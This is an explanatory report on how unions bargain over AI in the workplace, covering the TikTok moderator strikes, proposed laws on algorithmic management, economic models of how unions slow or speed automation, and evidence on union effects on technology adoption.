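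The union ver.di called a one-day strike at TikTok on 23 July. Its statement *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) objected to the use of AI and to the significantly worse conditions at the contractors. But in its bargaining demands, ver.di accepted that the jobs might be lost. According to the European Federation of Journalists, the strikers wanted severance worth three years' salary and a longer notice period, under the slogan "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" After five one-day strikes, they began a four-day strike in September.

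TikTok's moderators in Berlin lost on their main demands. Particle's *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, a news summary, says the union ver.di ended the dispute without a collective agreement. A conciliation board set severance of at least €17,000, rising with length of service, plus €3,000 for each child and €5,000 for a disability. Some people whose right to live in Germany depended on the job got a little more notice. For a moderator on a hypothetical salary of €40,000, the minimum is about five months' pay, while the union had asked for €120,000, or three years' pay.

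The strikes put little pressure on TikTok because it had already decided to do without the strikers. Even without a strike, the works council could have forced a compensation plan, so the moderators would probably have received something. The union might have won more a year or two earlier, when TikTok still needed people to moderate German posts.

In London, TikTok put hundreds of moderation and safety jobs at risk in August 2025, about a week before a planned vote on union recognition. Staff accused it of breaking up the union. TikTok denied this and said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and that software already made most removals. Dismissed moderators were still fighting the company in November 2026, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Both explanations could be partly true, but the timing shows how an employer can end a union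 drive by cutting jobs before the vote.

Data workers, who label examples or grade a chatbot's answers, have even less protection. In September 2025 more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. Some said the company had punished them for complaining about pay and conditions, and two filed charges with the NLRB. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. Some raters also believed they had been training a system to do the rating automatically.

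### Why organising is hard

High pay gave technology workers what Tim Newman, of the advocacy group TechEquity, described to Axios as an "illusion of protection". The protection was partly real while jobs were plentiful, because an engineer who disliked a manager could find another employer within weeks, which was easier than persuading 200 colleagues to vote for a union. Many technology workers are also paid partly in shares, so they gain if investors welcome job cuts. Layoffs since 2022 have weakened the case against unionising, but they have also made workers more afraid of losing their jobs.

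Outsourced workers face a different problem, because the company that decides how AI is used often doesn't employ them. In 2023 YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41–0 to unionise. The NLRB held that Google employed them jointly with the outsourcing company Cognizant, and that Google had to bargain. Google refused and went to court. In early 2024, while the dispute continued, the contract ended and the team lost its work. Cognizant said the contract had expired on its planned date.

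Employers can also use monitoring software to spot a union drive. Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, scored its shops on their risk of unionising, using data such as staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union office. The practice came to light in 2020. Managers can use such scores to decide where to send anti-union consultants before anyone has signed a union card, and the workers may never learn that the scores exist.

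Spying on employees to suppress organising is illegal in the United States. In testimony to a congressional committee, Steffens calls the penalties "laughably slight" and gives the example of employers having to post a notice admitting the offence. The purpose of monitoring is also hard to prove. A company can have a good security reason for logging messages, and the same log shows who has been talking to whom.

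The problem is worst for remote staff, who may know their colleagues only through the employer's software. Organisers at the University of California used Zoom, Microsoft Teams and email, but also knocked on doors. Private employers have more control, since the NLRB ruled in 2019 that they could generally bar employees from using work email for union business. A remote engineer may therefore have no safe way to find out who else is interested in organising.

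### Asking legislators instead

Laws can cover workers who will never have a union contract. American states can't simply order private companies to bargain over AI, because federal law governs private-sector bargaining, but they can set minimum standards. Most state proposals concern notice, disclosure or human review, and European proposals go further.

| Measure | Main terms | Status | Result |
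|---|---|---|---|
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7 | Notice of automated decision systems; no discipline or dismissal by software alone | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it in October 2025 | No new rights |
| New York's layoff form | Large employers must say whether automation contributed to a layoff | In use since March 2025 | About 160 companies filed in roughly the first year, and none said yes |
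| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide to suspend or dismiss a platform worker | Countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it | Too early to tell |
| European Parliament's request for a law on algorithmic management | Similar rights for workers in general | Parliament voted for it in December 2025 | Not law without a Commission proposal |

Governor Newsom objected that the California bill would require notices from companies that used even harmless tools, and pointed to privacy rules the state was already preparing. He was right that the notice requirement was too broad, since people who got a notice about every scheduling program would soon ignore them. But the bill's core requirement was narrower. A human would have had to look at other evidence before an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, much as the UPS contract requires for drivers.

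With a disclosure form like New York's, the state learns only what employers are willing to admit unless it audits their answers. Automation probably played a part in at least one of those companies' layoffs. But even an honest manager may not know how much AI contributed, and a cautious one has no reason to tick a box that invites bad publicity. The form could still be useful if it asked for facts that are easier to check, such as which software the affected department had bought in the past year.

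"Algorithmic management" is the usual European term for automated management. EU data protection law already limits decisions that software makes alone, but employers can still have a manager approve them. The Platform Work Directive adds rights for people who find work through apps, and it bars platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action. This would rule out a score like the one at Whole Foods, but only on platforms. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) notes that algorithmic management is spreading from platforms to ordinary employers, which is the best argument for extending the rules. European employers reply that data protection law, the AI Act and national consultation rights already overlap, and that more rules would cost small firms most.

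In Congress, the AFL-CIO's technology institute supports several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act. Its head, Lauren McFerran, told Axios that progress so far amounts to "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets. Much of the unions' effort goes into protecting state laws, which President Trump's December 2025 order opposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter responding to the order, in which unions and advocacy groups asked for a federal law that serves as "a floor, not a ceiling". Employers with staff in many states have a fair complaint about conflicting rules, but replacing those rules with a single weak standard would remove most of the protection.

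### The Economic Policy Institute's proposals

On 30 November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute and three partners, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, published a brief on protecting workers from AI. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to turn this knowledge into protection. It mainly recommends strengthening bargaining through bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, to make it easier for workers to get a contract.

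The PRO Act would fine employers up to $50,000 for many violations that now carry no fine. It would ban compulsory anti-union meetings and let the NLRB certify a union based on signed cards if the employer's misconduct had tainted an election. If a new union and an employer couldn't agree on a first contract within 90 days, either could ask for mediation, and arbitrators could then impose a two-year contract. ZeniMax's testers needed more than two years to get a contract, even though their employer had promised to stay neutral.

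Business groups have opposed the bill for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI:

- Arbitrators could impose terms on a business they don't understand, and neither managers nor workers would get to reject them.
- Certification by cards would expose workers to pressure that a secret ballot prevents.
- A stricter test of who counts as self-employed could cost freelancers work they value.
- Unions could charge fees to people who don't want to join, even in states that now forbid it.

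The objection to arbitration is the most serious where AI is concerned. If an arbitrator had set a two-year rule about chatbots in 2024, it would probably have been a bad rule. Arbitrators could reduce this risk by imposing a procedure for notice and bargaining rather than rules about particular tools. The objection to cards is weaker, because the bill would use them only after an employer had broken the law.

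The bill also doesn't settle whether an employer must bargain over the decision to automate. The Economic Policy Institute's earlier paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, suggested that Congress clarify the right to bargain about AI. For a newly organised software team, that change could matter as much as the easier election.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes sectoral bargaining, which covers a whole industry, and industry standard boards, on which workers' and employers' representatives help set minimum terms. California has had a board like this for fast food since 2024. Employers would object that a board binds firms that took no part in the talks.

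The PRO Act passed the House in 2020 and 2021 but not the Senate. The In These Times article *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urges unions to press the incoming Democratic Congress to make it a priority. But the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it, so it has little chance of becoming law before 2029.

### Where unions disagree

Unions agree more easily on a right to bargain than on what AI companies should be allowed to build. The building trades want data centres because they give electricians, pipefitters and labourers well-paid work, often under union agreements. Construction is one of the few parts of the economy where AI has clearly added jobs. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, normally a close ally of the unions, called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would mean these workers giving up current jobs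 to protect other people's jobs later. The Amazon workers who wrote the letter also want the company to put its climate goals ahead of a rapid build-out.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) funded its AI training programme with money from AI companies, mainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Its leaders argue that teachers will have to deal with AI anyway and should learn about it from their union rather than from a salesperson. Some teachers object that the companies are paying for access to classrooms. The money doesn't seem to have softened the AFT's bargaining demands, since its contract template is still fairly tough, but it could make the union slower to criticise one of these companies' products.

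National Nurses United, the parent of the nurses' association that picketed Kaiser, wants developers to prove that AI is safe for patients before hospitals use it, which would in effect halt the use of tools that have not been through clinical trials. The Teamsters want a person in every driverless truck, and the East Coast dockers oppose full automation. These unions represent people whose whole job a machine might do, or whose patients could be hurt if it failed. Office workers often use AI and like parts of it, and their unions mostly ask for a say in its use.

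The AFL-CIO has to speak for electricians, teachers and nurses at once. This probably helps to explain why its principles concentrate on notice, privacy and human review, which take no work away from any of them, and why it hasn't joined the calls to stop building.

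## Why might a union slow a technology, or speed it up?

A union can affect how fast an employer adopts AI even if it never asks for limits, because the wages and contract terms it negotiates change what the employer gains by automating. Some of these effects slow adoption and others speed it up, and several can operate at the same company.

### Sharing the returns after the money is spent

Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a system that will bring in $1.3 million. Once it has paid, the union can demand a share of the $1.3 million in the next pay talks, and the company can no longer threaten to cancel the project. If the union gets 30%, the company keeps $910,000, which is $90,000 less than it spent. A company that expects this won't invest.

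A company may invest less in a technology if it expects the union to claim a share of the returns after the company has paid for it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If *b* is the union's share, *R* the returns and *I* the investment, the company invests only if (1 − *b*)*R* is greater than *I*. With a union share of 30%, a $1 million project has to return more than about $1.43 million.

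Both sides lose when the project doesn't go ahead. If the union could commit to taking 30% of the net gain, it would get $90,000 and the company would get $210,000. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that without such a commitment, any union power reduces investment. Beyond a certain level of power, the union would do better if it were weaker.

Hold-up requires that the company can't recover its money. If it could resell the system for $500,000, the union could bargain only over the other $800,000. The company would keep $500,000 plus 70% of $800,000, or $1.06 million, and would invest. Companies rent much of their AI software by the month and can cancel it if the union asks for too much. Hold-up is therefore probably a bigger problem for automated cranes or expensive in-house AI systems than for chatbot subscriptions.

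To win a rise, the union also needs members who still work at the company. If a tool helps 80 people do better work, they can ask for a rise afterwards, which they can't do if it replaces them. The threat of hold-up may therefore push an employer towards tools that replace workers, which unions like least. Some economists expect the threat to increase investment. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) cites a model in which a company buys extra machines early to get a lower wage in later talks.

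### When people cost more than the machine

Higher union wages give a company more reason to replace workers with technology. Suppose a company pays 80 support staff $60,000 a year each, or $4.8 million in total, and a tool could do all their work for $4.5 million a year. The company would save $300,000 by buying the tool. If the staff earned $55,000 each, their wages would total $4.4 million and the company would keep them.

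*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies rents, the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union bargaining, licensing rules or an employer's choice to pay extra for loyalty and effort. Employers gain most by automating the jobs with the highest rents, but doing so can make the economy poorer even when it makes the company richer. The paper estimates that American automation between 1980 and 2016 pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could get elsewhere.

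If the same were true of the support staff, they would earn about $44,000 in their next jobs. The company would gain $300,000 a year, while its former staff would lose about $1.28 million. If their new wages reflected what they produced, the $4.5 million spent on the tool would free up labour worth about $3.5 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% over those 36 years, but that losing jobs that paid well above what workers could earn elsewhere cancelled out 60% to 90% of the gain.

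Their estimate covers rents of every kind, so unions account for only part of it. They also treat rents as fixed, but point out that employers and workers could avoid the waste by bargaining efficiently over jobs as well as pay. The support staff could keep their jobs by accepting $56,000, which would cost each of them $4,000 a year instead of $16,000. A layoff ban in exchange for a smaller pay rise is such a deal. But if the tool's price fell to $1.5 million a year, the staff would have to accept less than $18,750 each to compete with it, and no union would agree to that.

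### Severance and so-so automation

All automation displaces some workers, but it can also create work. If it makes a product much cheaper, customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and employers need people for the tasks that machines don't do. So-so automation displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly, so it creates little new work.

The World Economic Forum (2020) gives self-checkout as an example. Customers scan the goods themselves, which saves the shop cashiers' wages without making the task more efficient. Daron Acemoglu, who developed the idea with Restrepo, adds airlines' automated phone menus. The $4.5 million support tool is another example because it replaces 80 people but cuts costs by only about 6%.

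A contract can discourage so-so automation by making layoffs expensive. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) tested this idea in German workplaces in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*. They explain that an employer who bears part of the cost of displacement needs a larger saving before automation is worth it. If the support staff's contract gave each of them $30,000 in severance, dismissing all 80 would cost the company $2.4 million.

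| Annual cost of the tool | Annual saving in wages, after paying for the tool | Time to recover the severance |
|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million | $0.3 million | 8 years |
| $3.6 million | $1.2 million | 2 years |
| $1.5 million | $3.3 million | Under 9 months |
| $0.5 million | $4.3 million | Under 7 months |

The recovery time in years is *s*/(1 − *c*), where *s* is severance as a fraction of annual pay and *c* is the tool's cost as a fraction of the wages it replaces. Few companies would wait eight years to break even on software that might be obsolete in two, but nine months is a minor obstacle. A fixed severance clause therefore stops automation that would save little, but becomes less of a deterrent as AI gets cheaper. If the company insisted on breaking even within two years, the union would need severance of more than $82,500 a person to stop it from buying the $1.5 million tool.

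In this example the clause blocks the right tool, the $4.5 million version, which saves the company much less than the staff lose. The $1.5 million version saves it $3.3 million a year, well over twice their loss. The outcome is partly luck, because contracts usually base severance on pay or length of service, not on what people will lose. Like a layoff ban, the clause is also weakest where turnover is high.

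### Sharing what workers know

Unions can also make a technology more profitable. *The Two Faces of Unionism* (Freeman and Medoff, 1979) distinguishes a union's monopoly face, which raises wages, from its voice face. Voice means telling an employer about a problem instead of quitting over it. A union reduces two problems that discourage workers from speaking up: an individual has little reason to spend time on a complaint when everyone would share the benefit, and the employer may punish whoever makes it.

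Support staff know which customers' questions are really complaints and which instructions in the manual nobody follows. A company needs this knowledge to set up a chatbot well, but staff who expect the chatbot to replace them have good reason to keep it to themselves. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) make a similar point about factory workers, who may hide a better method for fear that managers will use it to cut piece rates or speed up the line. Freeman and Lazear argue that workers with secure jobs will work harder to learn skills that are useful only at their company, and will make concessions that encourage it to invest.

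Voice also helps when managers know something that workers don't. In one of Freeman and Lazear's models, workers would accept a faster pace if the company would otherwise close, but they can't tell whether managers are exaggerating. Suppose they value a normal pace at 100, a fast pace at 80 and losing the job at 40. They will refuse to speed up if they think the probability that the company is healthy exceeds (80 − 40)/(100 − 40), or two-thirds. Sometimes they will be wrong and the company will close. A works council that can see the accounts can prevent this mistake. The same reasoning applies when managers say a company has to adopt AI to survive.

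Employers may still oppose a works council that makes the company more productive. Suppose a council raises the surplus that a company and its workers share from $10 million to $11 million, but also raises the workers' portion from 20% to 30%. The company's portion then falls from $8 million to $7.7 million. Freeman and Lazear conclude that employers will grant workers too little power and that workers, given the choice, would take too much. This is their main explanation for why European countries require works councils by law.

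Giving workers a say in a technology may not be enough to win them over. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an Amazon-sponsored survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. The survey described an imaginary technology. Some workers learned only that their employer would give it to them, some that they could advise on how to use it, and some that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The promise of a bonus improved workers' view of the technology, but the promise of input made no significant difference.

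The experiment measured people's opinions of a hypothetical tool. It didn't test whether they would share what they know about a real one. Workers may also have given little weight to a promise of input that nobody could enforce. Still, the result suggests that a union offering cooperation should ask for money or job security in return, not just a seat on a committee.

### When a union prefers to resist

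Dowrick and Spencer ask when a union gains from a technology that lets each worker produce more. The employer needs fewer people for the same output, but it can also cut prices and sell more. Whether jobs rise or fall depends on the elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage rise in the number of workers an employer wants when labour becomes 1% cheaper. If wages stay the same, the percentage change in jobs is roughly the percentage gain in productivity multiplied by (elasticity − 1). A 10% gain cuts jobs by about 5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and raises them by about 5% if it is 1.5. In these terms, demand for West Coast dockers was more elastic than demand for newspaper printers.

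The elasticity is usually lower for a whole industry than for one company. If one customer support company adopts a good chatbot, it may take customers from its rivals and hire more people, while the rivals lay people off. A union that represents only the first company's staff can welcome the chatbot, but an industry-wide union also has to consider the jobs lost at the rivals. In research that Dowrick and Spencer cite, six of eight industry-level estimates of the elasticity were below 0.5.

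They therefore expect the most resistance from industry or craft unions where employers face little competition, and the least from single-company unions in competitive industries. The East Coast dockers and New York's newspaper printers fit the first description fairly well. The prediction also complicates the case for sectoral bargaining, because a union that covers the whole sector has less reason to want AI adopted quickly. But competition can also increase resistance. Using a model of two companies in different countries, *Globalisation and Union Opposition to Technological Change*, by Lommerud, Meland and Straume, finds that freer trade typically makes unions more hostile to labour-saving technology.

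A union's attitude also depends on how it values jobs against pay. One that cares mostly about pay may accept fewer jobs for a good pay rise. But most of the studies that Dowrick and Spencer cite found that unions put more weight on jobs than they would if they were maximising their members' total rents. Such a union would want a large rise as compensation for lost jobs, and it may not trust the employer to keep paying once the machines are running. This is the reverse of the hold-up problem, and a binding contract helps with both problems.

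Even so, outright resistance is unusual. In a 1984 survey of 775 British workplaces, also cited by Dowrick and Spencer, 6% of union representatives strongly resisted technical change, 27% slightly resisted it, and the rest were in favour. Unions may also care what the technology is for. In the model from *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021), they prefer new products to labour-saving processes. Staff at a publisher might therefore welcome an AI service that the company could sell to readers but fight a tool that wrote articles in their place.

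Layoff costs can make a union less resistant to a new technology but an employer more cautious about adopting it. Lommerud and Straume (2010), in *Employment Protection Versus Flexicurity*, model a union that can veto a new technology. If layoffs are expensive, the employer lays off fewer workers, so the union has less to fear. Better income outside the company, such as higher unemployment benefit, makes the union more willing to accept the technology and the employer more willing to buy it. Governments that want faster adoption may therefore do better to improve benefits than to make dismissal easier. The result for employers assumes that most layoff costs are legal and administrative. Severance pay may work differently, because it also raises workers' income if they leave.

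### Existing workers and future applicants

Freeman and Medoff argue that a non-union employer is most responsive to people who might easily leave or join, and they are usually young. Union leaders need current members' votes, so they give more weight to older workers who would find it hard to change jobs.

Suppose a new tool would eliminate 30 of the 80 support jobs, and the contract requires the company to dismiss the newest staff first. The other 50 workers would be safe and could outvote their colleagues to accept the tool in return for a pay rise. If the tool would eliminate 50 jobs, most members would be at risk and would probably vote against it. The union might therefore accept a cut of 30 jobs and later another 20, but reject a single cut of 50. In practice, members may oppose the first cut out of loyalty to their colleagues, or because they realise that later cuts could include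 them.

Future applicants have no vote, and a layoff ban does not help them. Someone looking for a first job would usually prefer the company to keep hiring, even at a lower wage. High severance can hurt applicants, because an employer who expects to pay it may hire fewer people. In the 1960 dock agreement, employers similarly gave their best guarantees only to fully registered dockers.

### Can slower automation be good for society?

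Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that companies can automate too fast even by the standard of efficiency, leaving fairness aside. This challenges the usual objection that slowing automation makes everyone else poorer. Displaced workers earn little while they retrain or look for work, and then their pay partly recovers. They would like to borrow against their future pay, but few lenders will give much credit to someone without a job. Money in the first few years is therefore worth far more to them than money later. Employers ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate.

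Beraja and Zorzi use American wage data since 1980 to estimate that companies left alone would complete half of the eventual automation in 16 years, and that taking 22 years would be better. A government could achieve the slower pace by taxing automation at about 5%, raising the tax to 7% over a decade and phasing it out by about year 25. Workers in automated jobs would gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations 0.08%, because slower automation means less output and less demand for work that complements automation. The overall gain would be 0.20%.

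The result depends on the government being unable to help displaced workers directly. A payment of about $20,000 would help the average worker in an automated job as much as the tax would. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that paying everyone affected would cost far more than the United States now budgets for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

Unions are a poor substitute for such a tax. They slow automation where they have members, which may not be where displaced workers are short of savings, and non-union rivals can take business from unionised firms. The tax would end once workers had time to change jobs, but a union has little reason to give up a restriction that still protects its members. The argument is stronger for notice and severance than for permanent bans. Notice lets people look for work while they still have a wage, and severance gives them cash when they can't borrow.

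The cost of delay also depends on how good the technology is. Putting off the $4.5 million support tool for a year would cost the company $300,000 and save its staff $1.28 million in lost pay. Putting off the better, $1.5 million version would cost $3.3 million for the same saving in pay. That would be worthwhile only if a dollar mattered more than two and a half times as much to the staff as to the owners and customers who would otherwise get it. It might matter that much to someone about to miss the rent, but severance would be a much cheaper way to help. If AI displaces people much faster than earlier machines did, more of them will run out of savings at the same time, which strengthens the case for delay, but society would also give up more by waiting.

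### What each mechanism predicts

These effects can offset each other. If a study found that unionised companies adopt technology at the same rate as others, the result could mean that unions make no difference, or that high wages encourage automation about as much as hold-up discourages it. Researchers can learn more by looking at jobs, pay and productivity as well.

| Mechanism | Adoption | Jobs | Wages | Productivity |
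|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Less, especially of equipment that is hard to resell | Safer at first, but at risk if rivals invest more | Higher at first, but perhaps lower later | Lower |
| High union wages | More, especially of tools that replace people | Fewer in the unionised company | Lower for those who have to move to other jobs | Higher per remaining worker, but little gain for the economy |
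| Displacement costs | Less so-so automation, with little effect on cheap and powerful tools | Fewer layoffs, but perhaps less hiring | Little direct effect | Larger gains from the tools that companies do adopt |
| Voice | More, or better chosen | Safer for existing staff | Higher if workers get a share of the gains | Higher |

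## Do unions change how fast firms adopt technology?

American companies seem to produce fewer inventions after a union narrowly wins a workplace vote. European companies with worker representatives often invest at least as much in technology as others do. There appears to be no causal estimate of how unions affect AI adoption. Even a large effect in unionised workplaces would change AI use across the United States by only a few percentage points, because unions cover so few employees.

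A union could affect whether and when a company adopts a tool, and what kind it chooses. Most studies record only whether a company has a technology on the day of the survey, which can mislead when the technology is spreading fast. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, almost ten points a year. If unionised workplaces were following the same path six months late, a survey would find them about five points behind, and a reader could easily mistake the delay for a refusal to adopt AI.

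### Comparing like with like

Unionised companies tend to be older and larger than others, and both characteristics affect technology use. Friedrich and Kagerl find that generative AI is most common in large workplaces and in young ones. Simply comparing unionised companies with others therefore gives a misleading estimate of unions' effect on AI use, because the difference in size biases it upwards and the difference in age biases it downwards.

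These differences can create a large gap in AI use even if unions have no effect. Suppose 60% of large companies and 20% of small ones use AI, whether or not they have a union. If unions represent workers at 50 of 100 large companies and 40 of 400 small ones, 42% of the unionised companies will use AI, compared with 25% of the others. Someone who ignored size would conclude that unions raise adoption by 17 percentage points.

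Researchers can adjust for a company's size, age and industry, but not for everything that matters. Workers may organise because their company is badly run and falling behind, in which case its old equipment would be a cause of the union rather than a result. Automation can also shrink a union by removing its members' jobs. The best studies therefore compare companies that ended up with or without worker representation almost by chance.

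### Close votes in the United States

A company where a union won an election with 51% of the votes is probably much like one where a union lost with 49%, so later differences between them are more likely to come from the union. *Do unions affect innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) used this comparison to study elections held between 1980 and 2002. The study started with 128,351 elections and kept 8,809, mainly by dropping those with fewer than 100 voters. Unions won 36% of the 8,809.

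Three years after a union victory, companies had 8.7% fewer patents than they would have had after a defeat, and other inventors cited each patent 12.5% less often. Citations are a rough measure of how important an invention is. The 8.7% figure only approximates the fall in the number of patents, because most companies in the sample had none in a typical year and the researchers added one to each count before calculating percentages.

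Bradley and colleagues found that after a union victory, the companies spent less on research, their inventors became less productive, and some of the more innovative inventors left. Companies also moved innovative work away from states where unions had won. Consistent with the hold-up theory, the effect was not statistically significant in "right-to-work" states, where unions can't require the workers they represent to pay fees and usually have less power.

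Other research makes it less certain that companies cut research because unions take part of the return. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that DiNardo and Lee, who also compared close union votes, found in 2004 that unions had little effect on wages, productivity or business survival. If a union that barely wins its vote hardly raises pay, it isn't taking much of the return on investment. Companies might still cut research because they fear what the union will demand later.

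Employers' hostility to unions may also contribute. Wang and Young (2022) studied union elections from 1981 to 2005, using a method that includes wins by wider margins. They found that unionisation reduced a workplace's employment and its chance of survival, particularly in manufacturing and other industrial sectors. They suggest that some employers avoid working with a new union by using other sites. Such employers may cut investment at the unionised site even if the union's demands are modest.

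For AI, the biggest limitation is that patents measure invention, not adoption. A bank that rents a chatbot doesn't file a patent for it, so the results are more relevant to companies that develop their own AI.

Broader reviews also find that unions reduce investment in innovation. In *Unions and Innovation*, Doucouliagos and Laroche (2013) used meta-regression, a statistical method that combines the results of earlier studies and tests why they differ. They found a negative effect in every country they considered, and it seemed to be larger in countries with more flexible labour markets, where employers face fewer rules on hiring, dismissal and pay. The effect had weakened over time, so an estimate from the 1980s may exaggerate the effect unions have now.

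Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, are more critical of American unions. They reviewed 147 studies for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and concluded that companies respond to powerful unions by cutting investment in research and long-lived equipment. They cite an estimate that labour conflict caused 55% of the fall in the Rust Belt's share of American manufacturing jobs between 1950 and 2000. That figure comes from an economic model and concerns jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about technology. They blame the American law that gives one union the exclusive right to represent a group of workers, not collective representation itself.

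### Worker representation in Europe

The best European evidence comes from a German reform. Until August 1994, German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. The reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones still had to comply. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker directors had no effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment in buildings and equipment, whereas the hold-up theory predicts less investment.

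This is good evidence that giving workers a voice doesn't have to discourage investment. It is weaker evidence about unions, because worker directors with a third of the board seats can see and argue about the company's plans but can't outvote the shareholders' directors.

Studies that look directly at technology disagree. Cazes (2023), in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, reviewed them for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries:

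- Belloc, Burdin and Landini used a 2019 survey of European companies and found that those with worker representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Representation also went with more training and more changes to how work was done, which may have made the technology more useful.
- Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found that German workplaces with works councils used less automation and digital technology. But councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work.
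- Onorato compared countries and found fewer robots where a larger share of workers belonged to unions.

Cazes points out that none of these three studies can show cause and effect. A later German study compared similar workers in plants that introduced robots and found that works councils did not hinder adoption. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) found that unionised companies were more likely to file patents than non-union competitors. This is also only a correlation, but it is the opposite of the American result.

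### Why the results differ

An American union usually bargains over pay with the company making the investment, so it can demand a share of the returns. A German works council can't strike for a share, and it generally can't bargain over pay that a sector-wide agreement already sets. It can tell managers that a machine is badly designed or insist on training, but it has much less power to claim the profits. The company therefore benefits from workers' knowledge with less risk of hold-up, in which workers demand a share of the returns once the money has been invested.

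American companies can also avoid strong unions by opening their next site in a state where unions are weak. Works council law applies throughout Germany, although a German company can still move work abroad. Long-term cooperation is a better strategy for a company that expects to deal with worker representatives wherever it operates.

This explanation fits most of the evidence, including the finding that unions harm innovation more in flexible labour markets. But nobody has tested it by placing similar companies under each system. American researchers also counted patents, while the German board study measured physical capital and the European surveys asked about robots. These different measures could explain some of the apparent difference between continents.

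### Evidence on AI itself

In 2023 Cazes reported that no econometric research existed on whether worker representation speeds up or slows down AI adoption. Several relevant surveys now exist, but there still seems to be no causal estimate and no 2026 study that compares AI use in otherwise similar union and non-union companies.

The most direct comparison is in *AI on the Workplace*, a paper by Domadenik Muren and Končan for the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting. It uses an OECD survey of 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. After adjustment for company size, industry and attitudes to AI, workers in Austria, Canada, France, Germany and Ireland were more likely to say their company used AI if it had union representatives. The estimates imply gaps of at most 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the country.

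The link was not statistically significant in Britain or the United States. The British estimate is close to zero. The American estimate is almost the same size as the German one but less precise, so the difference in significance is not evidence that unions have a different effect in the United States than in Germany.

There are good reasons not to rely on these results. The researchers label the paper very preliminary, and the survey dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Workers with a union representative may also know more about what their employer is doing. If a union newsletter mentioned a new AI system, for example, more workers would report it even if no more companies were using it.

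The OECD survey also found that companies in Germany and Britain were typically about twice as likely as American ones to consult workers or their representatives about new technology. Domadenik Muren and Končan found that consultation was associated with more AI use in every country except France and Ireland. But companies may consult because they have already decided to buy AI, so this doesn't show that consultation leads to adoption.

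*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work in 2024. The study measured how much say employees had, for example whether managers consulted them before setting objectives and whether they could apply their own ideas. In occupations well suited to AI, employees with more say were more likely to use it than others in the same occupation. This fits the idea that people adopt tools more readily when they can help decide how to use them. But the study measured individual influence, not union representation, and the link may arise because managers listen more to employees who like new software. The study also found no clear link when it compared whole countries.

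In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries, in most of which unions cover a larger share of workers. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 55% of this gap to differences in workers, occupations, industries and company size. Almost the whole gap disappears after also accounting for how much employers encourage staff to use AI. Unions could influence that encouragement, so the calculation doesn't rule out that they affect AI use indirectly.

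High collective agreement coverage evidently doesn't prevent fast AI adoption. About nine in ten Swedish employees have a collective agreement, yet Bick and colleagues report that 9% of Swedish companies used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, compared with 7% in the United States.

There is less evidence on what kind of AI employers choose. Cazes cites another paper by Belloc and colleagues, which found that jobs are more varied and less routine in workplaces with worker representatives. Such jobs are harder to monitor with software, so employers may have more reason to buy tools that help people do them. But a 2024 American survey described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) found that unionised workers were 33% more likely than others to report regular automated monitoring, and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks.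 Unions clearly haven't kept such software out, though they probably don't cause the difference, since they are common in large organisations and in jobs such as parcel delivery that employers have long tracked closely.

Better evidence may come from Germany. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project is combining company records with new employer surveys to study how works councils affect how much AI companies use and what kind. It runs from November 2025 to September 2028, and its page lists no results yet.

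### How employers get around limits

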